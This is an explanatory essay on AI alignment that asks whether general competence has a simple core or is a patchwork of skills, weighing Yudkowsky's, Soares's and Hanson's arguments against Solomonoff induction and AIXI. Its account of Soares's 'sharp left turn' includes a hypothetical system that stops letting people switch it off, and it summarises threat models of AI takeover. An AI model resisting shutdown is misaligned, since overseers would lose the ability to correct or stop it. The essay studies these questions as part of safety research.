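# Is General Competence One Structure or a Patchwork of Skills?

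## The argument that competence has a core and values do not

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about what happens when a system starts to work well in situations far from anything its developers prepared it for. According to one influential argument, its abilities will carry over to the new situations but its good behaviour will not, because ability has a simple common core and values do not. Critics suspect that competence is instead a patchwork of skills that carry over about as badly as values do.

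Developers train a modern AI system's abilities rather than writing them by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. They feed it an example, score the output with a formula called the loss function, and nudge each number in the direction that would have improved the score. This way of adjusting the numbers is called gradient descent, and training consists of repeating these steps many times.

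Generalization means performing well, or behaving as intended, in situations unlike those seen in training. Some generalization is trivial, since any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones. The argument is about much longer leaps, such as inventing a technology that a machine could not be allowed to fail at a million times first. Competence, or capability, is the ability to predict what will happen and choose actions that bring about a given result. A system is aligned if the results it pursues are the ones its developers or users intend. Competence can generalize to situations where alignment does not. For example, a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in English might understand the same request in a rarer language and answer it.

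### The premises

The best-known statement of the argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) carries on its site. Items 21 and 22 of the list hold the argument in compressed form. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. (Competence) Training corrects false beliefs and faulty ways of forming beliefs, because both lead to wrong predictions, and wrong predictions score badly.
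2. (Competence) One relatively simple structure explains why systems that predict and plan well in many domains are able to do so.
3. (Competence) Training that pushes hard enough tends to find this structure, and a system that has it performs well far outside its training.
4. (Values) The structure works with almost any goal, and a great many goals fit the same training record equally well.
5. (Values) Alignment has no comparably simple structure for training to find.
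6. (Conclusion) Once capabilities generalize far, they generalize further than alignment.

The core view consists of premises 2 and 3, the most sharply disputed claims about competence. Premise 1 also concerns competence but is much easier to believe. The conclusion is part of a broader, very pessimistic outlook. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes this outlook to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, and says that Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI laboratories do not share it.

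### How training corrects beliefs

Yudkowsky's phrase for premise 1 is "reality hits back". A wrong belief makes some of a system's predictions fail, and a bad method of updating beliefs makes more of them fail. Gradient descent then adjusts whatever produced the failures. He thinks questions like "what is the environment really like?" have a single answer, or a single group of answers, and that even a simple training process will lead a system there.

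*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, works through a case in which a model predicts the colour of the sky and the most likely colour occurs 80 percent of the time. If the model's score is the probability it gave to the right answer, reporting 80 percent scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (the supplement has 0.64, which leaves out the second term). Reporting 100 percent scores 0.8, so this rule encourages overconfidence. Developers instead reward the logarithm of the probability, which gives the accurate report the highest average score. Reporting 80 percent then scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while reporting 90 percent scores about −0.54. Reporting 100 percent scores minus infinity, because the model gave zero probability to an outcome that occurs one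 time in five.

Two systems that start from the same information and train under this rule should therefore converge on the same predictions as they improve, however different they are inside, because both are predicting the same world.

### The free parameter

The corresponding claim about goals is easiest to see in the standard formula for choice under uncertainty. An agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

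$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $s$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ measures how much the agent values $s$. $P$ represents the agent's beliefs, and the utility function $U$ represents its goal. The rest of the formula (multiply, add up, take the largest) is the same for every agent.

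In the supplement, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. Suppose each assigns a value of 10 to the pizza they like and 0 to the other, and that two unreliable shops, North and South, deliver one or the other more or less at random. Alice and Bob both think North sends pepperoni 80 percent of the time, based on its last ten deliveries, and that South does so 30 percent of the time. Then North sends thirty pineapple pizzas in a row. Its record is now 8 pepperoni out of 40, so they both lower their estimate for North to 20 percent.

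| | North, before | South, before | North, after | South, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of pepperoni | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Alice's expected utility | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Bob's expected utility | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Before the run of pineapple, Alice orders from North and Bob from South. Afterwards they swap. The same thirty deliveries correct the same mistake in both of them. Alice's disappointment is evidence about North but not against her taste, because no delivery bears on whether pepperoni is worth 10 or 0.

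Soares calls the goal a free parameter in this sense, since one can change $U$ without changing the rest of the machinery. Yudkowsky goes further in item 21. He says that a choice of utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom" and that training cannot determine it, because training only tests a system on a limited range of cases.

The pizza shop example also illustrates this argument. Suppose a developer trains a machine to order for Alice and grades it on its orders from North and South. A machine with Alice's own utilities passes, but so does one that assigns 10 to anything spicy and 0 to anything else, because pepperoni is the only spicy pizza either shop sells and the two machines place identical orders. Then a third shop opens that always sends chilli pizza, which Alice hates. The first machine ignores the new shop, while the second orders from it every night. If the second machine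 had only been wrong about what the new shop sells, one delivery would have corrected it. But it correctly predicted chilli, so the delivery gives it no reason to change its beliefs. The developer can penalize the order, but whether such corrections can teach values as reliably as deliveries teach facts is a separate question, and critics of the argument think they often can.

The formula cleanly separates $P$ from $U$, but a trained network might not. According to the supplement, real AIs don't have tidy prediction and steering modules, and good prediction already takes some planning, as when a physicist has to design an experiment to find out what will happen. The separation describes what a competent system does, and it doesn't imply that anyone could open one up and find the goal stored in one place.

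### Soares's attractor well

Nate Soares (2022), a close collaborator of Yudkowsky's, wrote that good capabilities form something like an attractor well. A ball on uneven ground near a deep hollow can start from many places and still end up at the bottom. In the same way, he argued, many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.

Soares compares competence to arithmetic. When four people pool their bags of apples and divide them between two of the group, the result follows from a few simple laws. The same laws apply to things other than apples, and someone who has grasped them can handle heaps they have never seen. Soares thinks a similarly simple logical structure underlies the lessons of good thinking. But the attractor well for competence does not determine what a system is optimizing for, and he sees no similar well that would pull its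 objectives towards the ones its developers prefer.

Soares illustrates the consequence with a fictional company, OpenMind. It trains its systems in video games and simulated worlds, where they follow goals given in English, let designated characters remove them from the game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as competently as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system slides into the capabilities well, which he calls the "sharp left turn". What it learned about not fooling itself carries over to new domains, but its willingness to let people switch it off doesn't, because being switched off would interfere with nearly any goal it might have.

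That last step goes beyond Yudkowsky's items 21 and 22. The free parameter alone implies only that nothing holds the goal in place. Soares also expects growing competence to break the restraints that training imposed, which requires a system that plans well and generally enough to work around them. His more pessimistic version therefore depends more heavily on premises 2 and 3.

Soares acknowledges that his position is hard to test. He said in advance that good answers to moral questions from a language model would not change his mind much, and he expects sceptics to stay sceptical until it is too late. But he also said that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and that seems the right place to look.

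### Moon landings and contraception

Both men rely on a single historical case. Natural selection shaped human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. It never selected for rocketry, yet humans reached the Moon. Humans also evolved hunger and a liking for sex rather than a concern for fitness itself. Those drives served fitness well enough for a long time, but when people became clever enough to pursue fitness deliberately, they invented contraception instead. On this reading, human capabilities generalized, but alignment with the "goal" of natural selection did not last. Yudkowsky defends the analogy as the only observed case of an optimizing process producing a general intelligence. That makes it worth taking seriously, but a single case can support only limited conclusions. Soares briefly mentions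 that critics attribute human success to culture rather than to anything in the individual brain, but he declines to argue the point.

### What the core is supposed to be

In item 22, Yudkowsky uses the Moon landing to make a claim about minds. He argues that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists and not just a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions. The structure is useful in so many places, he says, because the world is orderly.

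He does not say what the structure is. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Vika Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022) tried to make the claim more concrete by describing the structure as "a most effective way of updating beliefs and selecting actions". They speculated that this might be expected-utility maximization, the rule in the formula above. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) identifies general intelligence by its effects, as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory even though evolution never selected them for either. It grants that a narrow system could in principle match human scientists in one hard science, or do open-heart surgery, without the machinery for the rest of science, but says engineers will probably find the general kind first.

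In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares have since admitted that they have no formal description of generality and are unsatisfied with that. They propose judging it by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows, because nobody is born knowing how to build a Moon rocket. Elsewhere in the supplement they compare intelligences to engines. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel both produce motion but have almost nothing in common inside. They say the same of the stock market, the chess program Stockfish and the human brain, which all do some of the work of intelligence.

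This is hard to reconcile with item 22. If the insides of good predictors can differ that much, their agreement is no evidence that they share a structure, since premise 1 explains the agreement well enough. A table of past tides and a theory of gravity will agree about every tide in the table, but only the theory can be used to predict tides on another planet. Premise 3 requires systems that resemble the theory.

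### The patchwork challenge

On the patchwork view, broad competence is a large collection of separately acquired skills and pieces of knowledge, and a system looks general when the collection is big enough. The collection helps in a new situation only if one of its pieces happens to apply, which is roughly how values generalize according to the asymmetry argument. If competence is like that, premises 2 and 3 are false, and the argument can no longer contrast capabilities that generalize broadly with alignment that doesn't.

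Many people argue, in different ways, that competence has no single core. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, rejects the idea that general intelligence is unified and predicts AI systems that mix superhuman insight with errors few people would make, sometimes within one domain. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialized and its generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that no finite system is good at everything, but said that brains and AI foundation models have an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

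LeCun himself describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, which is very nearly the formula with $P$ and $U$. So one can accept the formula as a description of what competence does and still deny that anything general does it. Premise 3 also requires that learning some things makes a system good at others. Hassabis's reply, even if correct, doesn't establish this, because it concerns what a system could eventually learn, and a patchwork can also grow without limit by adding one skill at a time.

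The forum essay *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* illustrates the difference by comparing two systems. One has a thousand skills with no transfer between them, and the other has a hundred skills that each extend a little way into new domains. The first may well score higher on a broad enough exam, but the second is the dangerous one if it can use each new domain to reach the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which of these today's AI resembles. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* they allow that current systems may lack some important component of general intelligence and compensate with enormous amounts of practice and memorization. They also allow that one more invention, or four, might supply the missing component. Proof that ChatGPT is a patchwork would therefore weaken premise 3 as a claim about present training methods, but not premise 2, since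 a core might exist that those methods have not yet produced.

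## Four meanings of a single structure of competence

The claim that competence has a core can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

*Shared target* means that accurate beliefs agree because they describe the same world. Two good maps of Paris put the river in the same place, whoever drew them. *Shared method* means that every competent system follows or approximates one principle or algorithm of prediction and planning. The expected-utility formula is the obvious candidate. *Shared mechanism* means that systems trained in different ways develop similar internal workings, or that one mechanism within a single system serves many of its skills. *Shared performance* means that skills improve together and extend to tasks the system was not trained on.

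Simple addition shows how some of these meanings differ. An abacus and an electronic calculator both give 132 for 47 plus 85. One uses beads on rods and the other uses transistors, so they share a target but not a mechanism. They also share a similar method, since both work column by column and carry when a column overflows. A child who counts out 47 pebbles, adds 85 more and counts the whole heap also gets 132, but without carrying, so the child shares their target but not their method.

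How similar the methods of the abacus and the calculator are depends on how coarsely we describe them. At the coarsest level, every accurate system uses the same method, "get the right answer", so saying that two of them share a method tells us nothing. To be informative, a claim about shared method has to rule out some procedure that looks competent.

### Broad performance without a core

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour, yet has, he says, "the intelligence of a toaster". The number of things two people can type in an hour is enormous but finite, so the machine's programmers list every conversation of that length in which one side's contributions all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random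 and prints the next line. After each reply, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far.

The machine uses the same mechanism, the search, for every topic, but the search contributes nothing to whether an answer makes sense. The table's breadth doesn't enable the machine to produce replies beyond those it stores. It can reply to anything said within an hour but has no replies after that, and an examiner with only an hour would not discover this limit.

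Nobody could build a machine that converses by looking up whole conversations. If the person talking to it had just 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10⁹⁰ different sequences, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any real machine that converses as well must do something cleverer. This is only weak evidence for some shared structure, because a few thousand compact procedures, one per topic, would also fit in a computer.

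Block accepted that intelligent systems can work in different ways. He imagined Martians who write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose minds are designed differently from ours throughout, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. On his view, then, the table's inner workings can show that it isn't intelligent, even if no single mechanism is common to all intelligent systems. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. If the reply is right, a good enough test could expose such a machine from outside.

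A team of specialists can also do well at many kinds of tasks without a core. Suppose a firm employs a tax lawyer, a heart surgeon and several hundred other experts, plus a dispatcher who reads each request and passes it to the right expert. The firm would do well on an exam covering many fields, even though nothing the surgeon learns improves the tax advice and the dispatcher only has to recognize topics.

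Problems arise when a request doesn't fall within any one specialist's field. One example, from the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), is Columbus planning his expedition. He has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. A specialist can advise on each of these, but somebody has to weigh the advice. A standard algorithm can combine several experts who all predict the same thing, but it doesn't show how to connect a program that is good with people to one that forecasts the stock market. A dispatcher who could do that for any project would need much of what people mean by general intelligence, and the firm would no longer be a pure patchwork.

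### What each premise needs

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Where the argument needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared target | Separately trained systems make more similar predictions as they become more accurate | Systems with the same information stay equally accurate while disagreeing about the same cases | Premise 1 (item 21) |
| Shared method | Competent systems of many kinds approximate one rule and do worse when they depart from it | Equally competent systems follow rules with nothing informative in common | Premise 2 (item 22) |
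| Shared mechanism | Different networks develop the same internal parts, or disabling one part damages many unlike skills | Each skill has its own machinery | Premise 2 (item 22), read more literally |
| Shared performance | Learning one task improves others that have little in common with it | Gains stop close to what the system practised | Premise 3 |

The competence half of Yudkowsky's item 21 requires only a shared target and feedback. A system made entirely of separate tricks could have both, as long as each trick gets its own feedback. Item 22, a claim about why minds work, requires a shared method or mechanism. Premise 3 has the strongest requirement, that a system do well far from its training because training found the structure described in premise 2.

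The easiest evidence to collect therefore supports the least disputed premise. If ten language models agree about the boiling point of ethanol, the properties of ethanol explain their agreement.

### General intelligence as an all-or-nothing property

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), by Thane Ruthenis, is one of the boldest statements of the core view. It argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that systems with it work in a qualitatively different way from systems without it.

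Ruthenis supports this with an analogy from computer science. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies is not Turing-complete, but it would become so if it had stored instructions, the ability to repeat them until some condition holds, and unlimited memory. The threshold is therefore sharp, and a system needs only a few features to cross it. Probability theory provides a second analogy, since only one set of rules satisfies a few simple requirements on sound reasoning. So it is at least possible for a capability to be all-or-nothing, and for the structure of reality to permit only one way of having it.

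On this account, humans are past the threshold. They can think about any mathematical object, and when a system gets too big to hold in mind, they group its parts into a new object, as when they treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The new object obeys different rules from its parts, and people learn those rules too. Working memory limits what they can do, but pen and paper extend it, so Ruthenis counts the limit as quantitative. Any agent in a world larger than its mind would need the same ability, because it can never tell in advance what the next level of description will be like. The core is thus a "heuristics generator", which finds good rules of thumb in a new environment without a long period of trial and error.

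Ruthenis expects a core to make a system dramatically more capable, though not necessarily as soon as it forms. A new core might have little computing power behind it, and older habits might override it most of the time. Similarly, modern humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they started civilization.

Ruthenis nevertheless denied that the language models of 2023 had a core. If you tell a model that a variable called "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen a variable with that name. Ruthenis explains this with a tree of ready-made modules. Near the bottom is a module for learning a variable's name, with a blank for the name. Above it are modules for solving arithmetic equations, then equations in general, then mathematical reasoning. The prompt fills in the blanks in each. Other trees cover philosophy,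 physics and literary analysis. When asked to ponder the meaning of life as Genghis Khan, the model combines what it has stored about Genghis Khan with what it has stored about thirteenth-century philosophy. On this view, the model has a great deal of crystallized intelligence (stored knowledge and procedures) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something for which it has no procedure).

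Ruthenis firmly believes in a core, but this is a patchwork theory of language models. Even so, a module for mathematical reasoning that serves both algebra and calculus is already a shared mechanism, and if the tree of modules grows tall enough, the top one is a general problem-solving module that takes the kind of problem as an input. Ruthenis still distinguishes this from a core because the network can't make new modules; gradient descent made them all during training.

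The theory is also very hard to test, because any success by a language model might come from one more module, and a weak core would barely affect behaviour. Ruthenis admits that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a system has general intelligence until it is superhuman. The analogy with computers fails here, because Turing-completeness has an exact definition that a given system can be proved to meet, and nobody has a comparable definition of general intelligence. The sharpness of the line is therefore an assumption for now.

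### What universality leaves out

Hassabis relied on the same idea when he told LeCun that brains and AI foundation models could learn anything computable. He called both approximate Turing machines, as The Decoder reported. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) replied about two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but say it would hardly matter if brains were, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

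For example, a doctor might classify patients as ill or well by ten yes-or-no symptoms. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of symptoms, and a rule labels each combination ill or well, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits. A learner with less than 1,000 bits to store its rule can therefore represent fewer than one in 16 million of the possible rules, however it encodes them.

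This defeats the idea that people can learn just anything in practice, but Hassabis had already granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it meets. And nearly all of the unreachable rules are patternless lists that no doctor would ever need. Premise 3 requires a system that is good at rocketry, biology and persuasion, all of which belong to the one orderly world we live in. Whether those have enough in common for a single learner to master them is the real dispute, and the size of the space of all possible problems doesn't settle it. (Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which raise the same issue in a more exact form.)

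Turing-completeness doesn't settle the question either. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, is Turing-complete and isn't competent at anything. A universal system can run any program, but somebody or something has to find the right program first. A learner that tries every program until one fits its data can in principle learn anything computable. But if the right program is 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates of that length, and testing them all at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. A person who sees the pattern in an afternoon is universal in the same sense but has a different inductive bias, which is a learner's preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

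The two sides also argued about chess. LeCun said that humans are terrible at it because they lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues add that it is no longer hard to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess or 747s at all.

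Hassabis's reply is much better evidence for a core than anything about Turing machines, because it cites skills far beyond those that natural selection trained. Carlsen's losses show that a specialist can beat a generalist at the specialist's own game, which believers in a core have no reason to deny.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping generality as a goal and judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar test, based on how much a system can learn rather than how much it already knows. The two groups seem to roughly agree on what to measure, though they disagree about whether "general" means anything.

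### Minds as cities

The economist Robin Hanson defended the patchwork view well before language models. In 2008 he began a long argument with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects it along with later exchanges. They argued about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it went from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent, largely because they disagreed about what a mind consists of.

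Hanson thinks minds, like cities, work well mostly because a great many details are right, and these details depend on one another in ways that no one fully understands. New York is worth trillions of dollars more than other land of the same size because of how its people and businesses fit together. Theorists who discovered the deep mathematics of cities might design a vastly better one, use the profits to design a better one still, and eventually rule the world. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody expects such a theory to exist. He later said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

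Hanson drew on the history of AI for support. Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a self-improving program that Yudkowsky admired, and the experience convinced him that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He then started Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and proposed a test in which every English name in a system is replaced with a random string of letters to see what the system can still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count. Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

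Ruthenis's example of "vulpnftj" is a very small version of Yudkowsky's test, and language models pass it. But only one name in the prompt is random, and the rest is notation the model has seen many times. The example therefore shows that models manipulate symbols according to their role, at least in familiar settings, but it does not answer Hanson's objection.

Yudkowsky's best evidence for a powerful architecture was the gap between humans and chimpanzees, despite their similar brains. Hanson attributed this gap to culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made human culture precise and portable, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Culture also brings few benefits until a species has enough support for it, but then accumulates quickly. On this account, the Moon landing came from a long build-up of shared discoveries, without anything radically new in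 individual brains. This explains well where the knowledge came from, but less well why the same kind of brain can learn rocketry, contract law and the violin, none of which existed when that brain evolved.

Hanson predicted in 2011 that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast mental content and computing power, and only slightly to better architecture. Language models support his prediction about content and computing power. Lenat expected that people would have to enter the content by hand, but one fairly simple training procedure extracts it from text, which doesn't fit well with either man's view. This general procedure could still produce a patchwork of skills.

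Hanson's view could also undermine the other half of the asymmetry argument. He said that the content minds and societies accumulate implicitly contains values as well as beliefs. An AI that becomes competent by absorbing human content might therefore pick up human values along with human beliefs.

### The price of generality

Armstrong raised milder doubts in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He still thought general intelligence was possible and the thing most worth worrying about, but he suspected that people too easily assume a generalist is the best tool for any particular job. He pointed out that humans would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen complicated Turing machine.

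He illustrated the worry with a toy model. A mind has three scores from 0 to 100, for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose that (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so a builder should choose the most lopsided mind. Suppose also that abilities interfere with each other, so that combining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain yields only (21, 21, 5). Its power is 2,205, less than either specialist's 2,500. If they combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

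Armstrong invented the numbers to show that such a world is conceivable, and the outcome depends on them. If the same effort could produce a score of 14 in everything, the generalist would have a power of 2,744 and win. The dispute about cores then becomes a question of how much effort it takes to add a new ability to a mind that already has others, and whether the existing abilities reduce that effort. They would if the mind had a core, but not if it were a patchwork.

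In the comments, Wei Dai asked why evolution hasn't filled every niche with specialists if they need so many fewer resources. People become chemical engineers and programmers, but evolution never produced a specialist in either field. As for random Turing machines, nothing with limited computing power can predict them. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot, and that human society took a very long time to build on it. Wei Dai replied that a technological explosion would then begin as soon as some species crossed that minimum, while it was still a poor general intelligence in absolute terms, which leaves plenty of room for general intelligences better than us.

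Another commenter suggested that the closest thing to a general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which builds specialized modules for whatever domain it meets but isn't intelligent by itself. This is nearly the same as Ruthenis's heuristics generator. Both views could then be partly right, because a system could use one core learning process to build a patchwork of skills. Premise 3 would depend on whether the learner is part of the deployed system. It isn't in Ruthenis's picture of a language model, because gradient descent builds the modules and stops when training ends.

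## Prediction and planning as one ideal method

In theory, a learning process that works in every domain already exists. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published an ideal method of prediction in 1964, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added planning to it in 2000. Nobody can run either method, but both describe a possible core of competence far more precisely than item 22 does.

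*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) suggests that optimal intelligence may consist only of optimal prediction from experience and optimal decisions. If so, competent systems could share a method even if their internal mechanisms have little in common, because they would all approximate the same ideal.

### Solomonoff induction

One can restate almost any problem of learning from experience as predicting the next item in a sequence, and a computer can store the sequence as 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's method follows two old pieces of advice that seem to conflict. Epicurus recommended keeping every theory that fits the observations, while William of Ockham recommended keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff keeps them all but trusts the simpler ones more. His theories are computer programs, and a simple theory is a short program. The method has four steps:

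1. Choose a universal computer, the reference machine, and consider every program it can run.
2. Give a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next digit, each with its own weight.

Suppose the data so far are 101010 and only three programs exist. A 4-bit program prints 1s forever. A 5-bit program alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A 9-bit program alternates for six digits and then prints 0s forever. Their weights are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/512. The second digit eliminates the first program. The other two fit all six digits, but the 5-bit program has 16 times the weight of the 9-bit one, so the method gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent, that the next digit is 1. If the next digit is 0 instead, the 5-bit program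 is eliminated too. In the full version there are infinitely many programs, and some of them compute probabilities ("a 1 comes up 70 percent of the time") rather than definite digits.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a small K. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a million, because usually no description of them is much shorter than the full list. A random process also has a K, which is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. A fair coin has a small K, even though a long record of its tosses almost certainly has a large one.

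K limits how badly Solomonoff's method can do. Let $M_t$ be the probability that the method gives to a 1 at step $t$, and $\mu_t$ the true probability, both based on the digits so far. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Solomonoff published the first estimate of this kind fourteen years after the method, and Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. If the shortest description of the true process takes 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, even over an infinite sequence. Predicting 80 percent when the true probability is 70 percent adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 34,700. Over the first million predictions, the expected squared error averages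 at most about 0.00035.

The bound holds because the true process is one of the theories in the mixture and has a weight of at least 2^−K, so the method gives every sequence at least 2^−K times its true probability. This means that the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the method's probability never exceeds K ln 2. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of one term per prediction, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error of that prediction. The expected total squared error is therefore at most (K ln 2)/2.

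If the sequence contains no randomness, a simpler argument works. Whenever the majority vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the shortest correct program keeps its weight of 2^−K throughout, so the vote can be wrong at most K times.

This supports the core view, because one short method learns tides, grammar and chess notation without a special part for any of them. But the bound grows in proportion to K, and 1,000 bits is only about 125 typed characters. If the shortest description of some process takes a billion bits, the bound is 347 million. Solomonoff induction is therefore compatible with Hanson's claim that minds owe most of their ability to content, since what the short method has to learn may be very long.

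### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only watches. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extended it to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. At each step the agent, which he named AIXI, takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number. Its programs take the actions as input and print observations and rewards. At step $k$ of a life that ends at step $m$, AIXI chooses

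$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}r_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rightmost sum in the formula is Solomonoff's. It adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would print exactly these observations and rewards on the reference machine $U$, given these actions. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end. AIXI uses the alternating maxima and sums to look ahead, averaging over what the world might do after each action and assuming that its next action will also be the best available. The whole formula is the expected-utility rule, with total reward as the utility and Solomonoff's weights as the beliefs.

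For example, suppose AIXI has two buttons, and only two programs still fit its experience. In both, the left button always gives a reward of 0.4. The right button always gives 0 in the 20-bit program and 1 in the 22-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. With one press remaining, the expected reward is 0.2 for the right button and 0.4 for the left, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses remaining, pressing left every time gives a total of 4. Pressing right once and then sticking with the better button gives an expected total of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.4 = 4.88. So AIXI tries the right button, although Hutter never wrote a rule for exploration.

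AIXI receives reward as part of its input, so it has to learn what produces reward in the same way it learns everything else. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI's initial weights cover reward functions as well as environments, and that it is very uncertain about both at first. Experience corrects its beliefs about what produces reward but never changes the instruction to maximize total reward. That instruction is a free parameter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) starts with an agent that can have any utility function over histories and obtains Hutter's agent by setting the utility equal to the reward.

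Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He and Shane Legg later defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by construction. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter says the theory reduces the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones, and he compares it to quantum electrodynamics, which he calls a complete theory of all chemical processes. The comparison is good but gives the core view little support. Even if a few equations govern all of chemistry, chemists still need thousands of separate facts and techniques, because the equations are too hard to solve for most substances.

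### The ideal is uncomputable

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. A computer can make a provisional choice for AIXI and revise it as more programs finish, but it can't in general tell whether its choice is final. For this reason, Hutter's retrospective *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm.

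Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run. It considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes it as a brute-force search through all such programs at every step and calls it computable in principle but completely unrealistic.

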